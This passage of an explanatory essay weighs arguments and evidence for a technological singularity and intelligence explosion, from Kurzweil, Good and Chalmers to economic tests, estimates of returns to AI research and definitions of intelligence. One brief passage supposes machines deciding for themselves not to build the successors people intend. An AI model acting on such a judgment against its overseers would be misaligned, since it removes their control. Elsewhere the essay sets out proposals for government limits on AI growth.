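Kurzweil's 2005 book drew on data from the physicist Theodore Modis, who is one of his critics. In 2002 Modis assembled milestones in the history of the universe, treated them as equally important, and took shorter gaps between them to mean faster growth in complexity. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the data. The S-curve fit better, and it implied that change is now about as fast as it will ever be and will slow down.

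An S-curve is hard to tell apart from an exponential early on. An S-curve with a ceiling M follows dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M). When x is 1 per cent of the ceiling, its growth rate is only 1 per cent below that of a pure exponential, and estimates of prehistoric events are far less precise than that. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that there is no ceiling. Modis's own fit has the same problem, because the date of the peak depends on a few recent milestones.

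Kurzweil argues that S-curves describe particular methods, not technology as a whole, which always moves on to a new method. The usual objection, which he illustrates with rabbits in Australia, is that growth stops when resources such as food and space run out. He replies that technology draws on human ingenuity and on tools built in earlier stages, which are not used up in the same way. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computation but does not expect computation to reach it this century. His argument shows that an early ceiling is not inevitable, but not that each new method will arrive in time. A series of small S-curves can also combine into a large one that levels off.

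Kurzweil's use of fifteen lists answers the charge that he picked the milestones to suit himself, but all the lists come from people who lived at about the same time. Suppose a historian remembers great events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gap after each event is half the time from that event to today, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, and events seem to become more frequent without limit as they approach the day the historian draws it. Someone in 1900 with the same habits of memory would have drawn the same line, with the limit in 1900. Events may have become more frequent, or people may remember recent ones in more detail, and the chart can't separate the two. Lists compiled in different centuries would be a better test.

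### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*MIT Technology Review*, October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the law on different grounds. They granted that hardware might go on improving, but thought that writing the software for human-level intelligence would require a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works. They argued that such understanding does not grow exponentially, because the further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. They called this effect the "complexity brake". In the terms used above, knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, but with p below 1.

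Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He compared his law to thermodynamics, which can predict the behaviour of a gas even though the path of each molecule is unpredictable. He also argued that the brain is less complicated than it looks, because its design has to fit into the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression. He attributed the rest of the brain's apparent complexity to repetition and learning.

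The genome argument is weaker than it sounds, because a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand, and the genome works only inside a cell and a body that do much of the work of building the brain. But Allen and Greaves were also wrong about where the brake would slow progress. Engineers have since trained large networks on data to write, translate and program, without a scientific theory of the mind. Kurzweil had not favoured that route either. His 2001 essay called copying the brain's design the "most compelling" way to get the software.

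Rising costs could limit how fast technology accelerates. Roodman notes that keeping up Moore's law is getting more expensive, but also that the world has never had more to spend on it. In his models, an explosion can happen even when ideas are getting harder to find. The outcome depends on whether research budgets grow faster than research gets harder.

### Economic tests

Even if computing improves forever, the rest of the economy might not follow. The economist John Quiggin made this argument in 2005, in a response to Kurzweil's book that was reissued in October 2026. If people keep doing much the same things with computers as the price drops, total spending on computing falls until computing is almost free and stops adding to growth. If they instead move more of their activities onto computers, total spending rises and a growing part of the economy improves at the speed of chips. Growth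 continues at its familiar pace only if spending stays about the same, a balance Quiggin considered precarious.

The Yale economist Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used measurements to examine this kind of reasoning. He accepted that the cost of computing fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. But electronic output cannot replace food, and making almost anything also takes labour, energy and materials.

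Nordhaus looked first at what consumers buy, using US data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929. The goods whose prices fell fastest made up a slightly smaller share of spending over time, so as computing gets cheaper, its share is more likely to shrink than to dominate. This shift reduced growth by only about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if the share of these goods had risen, consumer demand could not have produced a singularity in his model, because growth could never exceed the rate in the fastest-improving sector.

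Production could accelerate without limit if firms can replace labour easily enough with information capital, such as computers and software. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do this. Below 1, labour remains a bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. Above 1, capital does more and more of the work, and because the economy can produce more capital but not more workers, growth speeds up without limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages also soared, even though almost all income went to the owners of capital.

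Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to US data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015:

- **Can capital easily replace labour?** The result was ambiguous. The elasticity was close to 1, and the data could not show which side it was on.
- **Is productivity growth rising?** No. It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014.
- **Is capital's share of income rising?** Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about that level, which is how he defined the singularity.
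- **Is the amount of capital per unit of output rising faster and faster?** No. It had been falling slowly since 1960.
- **Is information capital a growing share of all capital?** Yes, but it would need more than a century to dominate.
- **Are the statistics hiding a boom?** No. If firms were getting much better computers than the figures record, productivity in other industries should have been rising quickly, and it wasn't.

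Nordhaus's two positive results are less reassuring than their dates suggest, because he got "100 years or more" by extending recent trends at a steady pace, whereas the hypothesis he was testing predicts that those trends will speed up. His negative results don't have this weakness, but they cover the economy before the current generation of AI.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's exercise and keeps three of his six tests. Two of the dropped tests are hard to measure regularly. The third is the capital-to-output ratio, which the lab thinks might fall in a growth explosion because each machine would produce more. The 1 July 2026 update covers twelve indicators. Two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence, and the other six are neutral. Overall, the lab sees "no decisive evidence".

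The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates the evidence as strong for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before today's AI, and the lab compares them with their 2010 level, so the continuation of an old trend can score as strong. The growth rates of output and productivity, which would have to rise in any economic singularity, are all rated neutral. Only the rating for interest rates has changed since the lab's earlier edition, from neutral to mild.

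### The latest figures

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, draws a more confident conclusion than the one in the lab's tracker. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reports his view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025. He thinks new technology follows a J-curve, in which firms first pay to reorganise and only later "harvest" the gains. Ma also cites Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter while employment there fell.

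The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* takes the opposite view. It cites an estimate that the share of American workers using generative AI in their jobs rose from 31 to 41 per cent in the year to November 2025, but only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used it every day. One good year cannot settle the disagreement, because productivity growth fluctuates from year to year. Even a doubling from a low base, though a welcome recovery, would be far short of a singularity.

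Official forecasters do not expect a dramatic change in economic growth. According to *AI's phony war?*, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project US growth of under 2 per cent a year for the next decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Forecasts like these mostly extend the recent past, so they would probably miss a real break from the trend.

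Output may also be the wrong thing to measure. Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that GDP is a good guide when comparing countries or decades but a poor one when comparing directions technology might take. Of two possible futures, the one with slower GDP growth could often be better to live in. If he is right, technology could advance enormously without much sign of it in GDP growth. Slow growth would then not be strong evidence against accelerating change, but the claim would also lose its most obvious test.

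World output grew by an average of 3 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Mint's *Recessions have become ultra-rare. That is storing up trouble*, while Roodman's hyperbolic curve implies more than 7 per cent for those years. Output in 2019 was still close to his curve, just as world population was still on schedule in 1994. If growth stays at 3 per cent, output in 2037 will be about $125 trillion in 1990 dollars, compared with $500 trillion on the curve.

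## The argument that passing human intelligence starts a runaway

Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement in a machine helps with the next, so slow growth in output is only weak evidence against it.

### Good's argument, step by step

Good made his case in a few sentences. With the unstated premises filled in, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
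2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
5. That machine and its successors will use their ability to design better machines.
6. A series of ever better machines will therefore follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

There is a gap between steps 3 and 6, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to improve on itself. Chalmers closes the gap by arguing that if people designed the first such machine, it is one of the machines people can design. Since it can design a better machine than any person can, it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the one after that.

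This shows that each machine is better than the last, but not by how much. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The series never ends and each machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who started it.

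### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers published a stricter version of the argument in 2010, partly to show opponents exactly what they would have to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+.

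"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so his timetable is far slower than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Philosophers such as John Searle object that an emulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that merely acted like a superintelligence would transform the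 world just as much. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. If they use an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, AI+ should follow. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence all the time but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. AI companies have done both many times since Chalmers wrote.

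To get from AI+ to AI++, he needs what he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who began the process. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

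Chalmers's argument can also work without a general measure of intelligence. It can use any ability that, as it increases, makes a system better at building systems with even more of it, and he suggests programming. A runaway in programming ability might not improve other abilities, such as solving scientific problems or making peace. He considers this an open question but suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make the result interesting.

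Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely thing to prevent a runaway. Governments might ban the research, or the machines might decide that creating successors was not in their interest. When he asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point about a ban, they agreed that the government would not impose one, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first. He also acknowledged that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expected the energy supply to last for many generations of machines.

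### How large the gains must be, and how fast

The gains grow or shrink like Yudkowsky's chain reaction, which grows without limit at a factor of 1.1 and dies out at 0.9. If the first gain is 1 and each later gain is r times the one before, the gains add up to 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. When r is exactly 1, every cycle adds the same amount and progress is steady.

Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with arguing in 1985 that machines designing faster machines would finish each design cycle more quickly than the last. If the first cycle takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into four years, just as infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time on a hyperbolic curve.

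| Gains | Every cycle takes two years | Each cycle takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | Total of 4.1 after 10 years and 9.95 after a century | Total approaches 10 as year 4 approaches |
| r = 1.1 | Total of 6.1 after 10 years and about 1,160 after a century | Total passes every level before year 4 |

If each cycle's gain is a tenth smaller than the last, faster cycles only bring the process to the same ceiling sooner. A fast machine of modest intelligence could still do a great deal, and Chalmers thinks it would produce some of the effects of an explosion.

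The halving cannot go on for long in practice. After 20 halvings, a two-year cycle would last one minute, but a cycle that includes training a large AI model takes weeks or months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the length of a cycle rapidly approaches zero. He also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date, as Kurzweil's double exponential is. The difference would matter little to people living through such growth.

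Shrinking gains don't always imply a ceiling. If the first gain is 10 per cent and the next ones are a half, a third and a quarter of the first, and so on, their total has no limit. But a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, which is too slow to be called an explosion.

Human intelligence is not a special threshold in this arithmetic. A machine could pass it with r at 0.9, and the process would fade out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point using a "reproduction number", an idea borrowed from the study of epidemics. This number works much like r and compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In that model, it need not cross 1 at any particular level of ability. More productive research can also speed up progress without making the process self-amplifying. Chalmers had also allowed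 that a system far below human level might start the process if it could improve itself, though he knew of no clear example.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. His five objections concern the growth that is supposed to follow.

He begins by asking for extraordinary evidence, because it would be extraordinary for machines to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Expert opinion does not provide that evidence. He acknowledges that a nontrivial minority of AI researchers accept the singularity hypothesis, and cites a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2017. The median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 40 years, but someone can expect human-level AI without expecting it to start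 a runaway.

Thorstad makes this objection easier by choosing a demanding version of the hypothesis. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold, and he regards such exponential growth as often too slow to count. Chalmers's "within decades" would include it. Predicting 20 years of steady doubling is still a strong claim, but it requires less evidence than predicting infinite growth in 18 months.

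Thorstad's objection with the most data behind it is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. For computer chips, he relies on a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued to hold only because the industry kept adding people and money. In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, Harris says this undermines Bostrom, who assumed in 2014 that roughly constant effort produced the steady doubling. Thorstad adds that machines would also find good ideas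 increasingly hard to come by.

However, the figures for chips are less damaging to the runaway argument than they look. If research productivity fell eighteen-fold while the pace of progress held steady, research effort must have risen eighteen-fold, which is slightly more than four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort, even though each new doubling was harder than the last.

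Chips do not do chip research by themselves, so the industry had to find the extra research effort elsewhere. Machine researchers, by contrast, would increase the amount of research machines could do. If doubling their effort slightly more than doubled that amount, progress would accelerate even as ideas got harder to find, as in Roodman's models.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Some of the slow parts are physical, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and nobody can make all of that a thousand times faster overnight. One reply is that a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year, and that machines could also work on the slow parts. The objection is convincing against a runaway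 that continues through many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against a short one.

His fourth objection is about physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them causes overheating, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. But the limit for transistors is not the limit for intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the highest level that physics allows. Better software also gets more from the same chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700.

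Lastly, Thorstad argues that more computing power yields surprisingly little extra intelligence. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

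The same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, though. On the Elo scale for chess, a 400-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score about ten times the weaker player's, whatever their ratings. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so when the lead grows linearly, the ratio grows exponentially. Chalmers concedes that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. Asking how much more research a better machine gets done avoids this problem, because the answer doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence.

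Thorstad's criticism of the proportionality thesis is harder to answer. Chalmers supports the thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a small difference in their design ability led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The comparison also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Showing that returns will hold up for 49 generations would require measurements rather than one anecdote from the 1930s and 1940s.

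### Measuring the return on AI research

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to work out whether the feedback in AI research is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same computing power, more capable AI gets more research done, and more research leads to better algorithms.

The calculation requires an elasticity for each link in the loop, meaning the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. With a strength above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

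Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first elasticity, from research to algorithms, by comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the numbers of researchers and chips, which gives a value of 1. They estimate the elasticity from algorithms to capability at about 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, rise with computing power.

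The remaining elasticity, from capability to research, is the hardest to measure. For the loop to reach 1, it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that one more point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. The authors estimate from companies' reports on their engineers' productivity that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision.

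That puts the strength of the loop, r, at about 0.6. At that value, a first gain of 1 leads to total gains of about 2.5, and then the process stops. AI would speed up AI research without setting off a runaway.

The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper lists other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. Putting those two figures into the same calculation, with everything else unchanged, gives about 0.2, which means a process that quickly fades, and about 1.2, which means a runaway. In a July note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

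They also think the feedback is getting stronger. But AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, though it did not say what the share was.

Other researchers give higher figures for the return on research. A September 2026 paper examines what would happen if machines automated AI research completely. Its 22 authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites historical data from three areas of AI research that put the return at about 1.2 to 1.9. If machines did all the research and returns stayed that high,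 progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

With a return of 1.9 instead of 1, the loop in Cunningham's model would already have a strength of about 1.1. This comparison is rough because the two papers may define the return slightly differently. Still, much of the disagreement between "not yet" and "already" is about the size of the return, which nobody has measured well.

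The 22 authors also rely on the fact that AI systems can be copied. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises the paper, contrasts the few thousand people who now work on the most advanced AI with the equivalent of millions of machine researchers. But these researchers would have to share the computers they need for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments limit the pace of research, extra researchers would mostly be waiting for computing time. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results are inconclusive.

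Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to take over human research work would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. A 2025 Forethought study by Eth and Davidson, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that past software progress was not self-sustaining without additional feedback loops. The case for an explosion therefore depends on the feedback loop created when AI takes over the research.

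The loop might also accelerate without changing much outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Machines learn best where they can easily check their answers, as in optimising code, so the narrow abilities could improve much faster than the broad ones. Chalmers raised an earlier form of this doubt when he questioned whether a runaway in programming ability would improve other abilities too.

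The economists also expect "growth spurts" that stall. If training a model takes two equally expensive steps and AI can make only one of them cheaper, the total cost only halves even when that step becomes free. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the 22 authors accept that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and falling returns could slow or prevent an explosion. They want governments to be able to limit how fast AI abilities grow and to halt dangerous experiments, which would put what Chalmers calls a defeater in place in advance.

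### How much AI research machines already do

AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. GovAI reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work as well as to do it. The figure also measures the share of work done by AI, not how much faster the work went. Research would hardly speed up if AI took over a quarter of the tasks but people already had enough time for them.

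The same problem affects figures on code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing all their code themselves, to getting short pieces from chatbots, to letting agents write whole files. According to company figures in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic's coding agent came out, and each person produced about eight times as much. An eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in research, since agents can write long programs to test poor ideas.

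Estimates of actual productivity are lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document that put the gain from one of its 2026 models at roughly four times. Both figures come from asking people, who may misjudge how much faster AI makes them. On tests of AI research skills, models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they fail most complex debugging problems.

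METR also measures AI ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its test has too few long tasks, and the newest models had reached that level by May.

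An intelligence explosion would at first make time horizons double faster, but other causes could do so too. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- or fivefold a year, and the companies were doubling or tripling their staff. METR's chart of time horizons can't separate the models' own contribution from the effect of this extra spending, so it can't show whether the models caused the speed-up.

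A smaller METR experiment comes closer. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for every 1 per cent gain in speed, although METR stresses that this is very uncertain. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

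METR then gave the task to six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. They started from the 78th record, after people had already found the easy improvements. That made the test hard, but any machine that had to improve on the best existing AI would start from a similar position.

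## What counts as intelligence at the threshold

Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, but the intelligence explosion he describes depends on only one of them, designing machines. A system that improved AI faster than any human team could therefore start an explosion even if it couldn't follow the plot of a novel and so wasn't ultraintelligent. A mediocre AI researcher that surpassed everyone in law, medicine and diplomacy could transform society without starting one.

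*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "AGI", a machine that matches a well-educated adult, from "recursive AI", a machine that can do all the work of AI research and development by itself and produce markedly more advanced systems. Either could arrive first. The best-known measures of intelligence mostly track general ability, so a machine could meet them and still be well short of the intelligence threshold.

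### Passing for a person

Alan Turing avoided defining intelligence when he proposed his "imitation game" in 1950. In the usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and decides whether it is a person. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a March 2025 result in which people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they judged actual humans to be. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls the game "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence".

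The game also can't track a runaway, which would take place entirely above human level. A judge would easily identify a machine that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers, so a machine far above human level has to hide its ability in order to pass.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more basic objection, that good answers alone don't prove intelligence. In principle, a huge look-up table could store a good reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. It could never exist in practice, since there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible strings of 1,000 characters in a 30-character alphabet and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. The objection matters less for the runaway, which depends on a machine producing better designs than anyone had before, because whoever filled in the table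 would already need to have those designs.

### One score for every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without using humans as the standard. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed about 70 informal definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards.

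One example in their paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. With fair coins, a guess of one head wins half the time, while a guess of none or two wins only a quarter of the time. An intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Their formula adds up an agent's results across all such environments:

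Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is finite by definition. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple environments count for far more.

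Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a K of 100 or less, even though almost all environments have a higher K. K also depends on the language the programs are written in, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that the right choice of language can make any single environment determine almost all of an agent's score. In a language with a one-symbol command for chess, Deep Blue might outrank every human being. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice of language, for example by using the simplest possible machine to run the programs.

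The formula doesn't specify what score counts as human-level, and it doesn't measure speed. The agent and environment take turns, so an agent that thinks for a year before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves after thinking for a second.

### Learning instead of skill

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of an absolute scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill can come from intelligence, but that developers can also make a program good at any task they know about in advance by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses what it already knows and what it experiences to gain new skills. If two programs start with the same knowledge, and one masters an unfamiliar game in 10 hours of play while the other needs 10,000, the first is much more intelligent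 by this definition, even though they end up equally good. The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea by giving machines unfamiliar visual problems.

Chollet also denies that human intelligence is universal. People are good at puzzles in two dimensions, worse in three and almost helpless in four. They can find a short route through a small set of points very efficiently, but when psychologists ask for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of thumb. He concludes that intelligence is general only over some range of tasks, and that researchers should compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people.

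On this view, a machine reaches human level when it can learn the whole range of human skills as efficiently as people do. Efficient learning matters to the runaway because improving the best existing AI means solving problems that nobody has solved, so there are no worked examples to copy. But it isn't strictly necessary, because a machine that learns slowly could still become an excellent designer if it had enough data and computing power.

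### Breadth and depth

Other researchers measure AI against human performance. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI". The scheme, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). The Go program AlphaGo, for example, has superhuman depth but hardly any breadth.

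*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the scheme's "Competent" level for AGI, meaning a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. At the scheme's highest level, a system outperforms even individual experts. An AI that was better than every expert at AI research, but at nothing else, would still count as narrow, although AI research is the one narrow ability the runaway needs.

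Hendrycks and colleagues give a score out of 100 instead. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, using a standard psychological model based on more than a century of research with ability tests, and give each a weight of 10 per cent. The abilities are:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
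- vision
- hearing
- speed at simple tasks

The paper's scores, which leave out physical skills, are 27 per cent for GPT-4, from 2023, and 57 per cent for GPT-5, from 2025. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead, because a system that scores 90 per cent could still have complete amnesia. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Nick Bostrom, who compares current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Amnesia would be a serious handicap in research, where people learn from weeks of failed attempts. Developers partly get around it by giving models very long inputs, but this gets expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt it will work for tasks that need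 weeks of accumulated context.

Even a perfect score would not put a machine at the intelligence threshold. Most well-educated adults can't design a better AI model, so a machine that only matched them at everything couldn't do it either. A company could run a million copies of it, but a million people with no talent for AI research might not make much progress. The first machine to match people at everything would probably be far better than them at many things, as today's models already are. AI research might be one of those things, but the definition of AGI doesn't require it to be.

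Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence: the system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and finish in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them, and no machine could ever beat them. This bar is too high to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, because a machine as good as a few hundred AI researchers might already be able to build a better version of itself.

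### Whether there is a single ladder

In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that it makes no sense to ask whether machines have surpassed people, because the two can't be ranked on a single scale. AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs and learns continuously by acting in the world, whereas a language model has no body or needs, and its internal settings stay fixed after training.

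In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. They accept that general intelligence exists, as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but argue that any attempt to reduce it to one number will be arbitrary. If they are right, it is meaningless to say that a machine's intelligence has doubled, which is a problem for any version of the runaway that relies on intelligence growing exponentially.

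One reply uses Chollet's comparison with physical fitness. Fitness has no single unit, but people who run well also tend to swim well, so it is reasonable to call one person fitter than another. Scores on intelligence tests are similarly correlated. But these are correlations among humans. A person who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly plan a shopping trip, while a machine that can prove it might not be able to.

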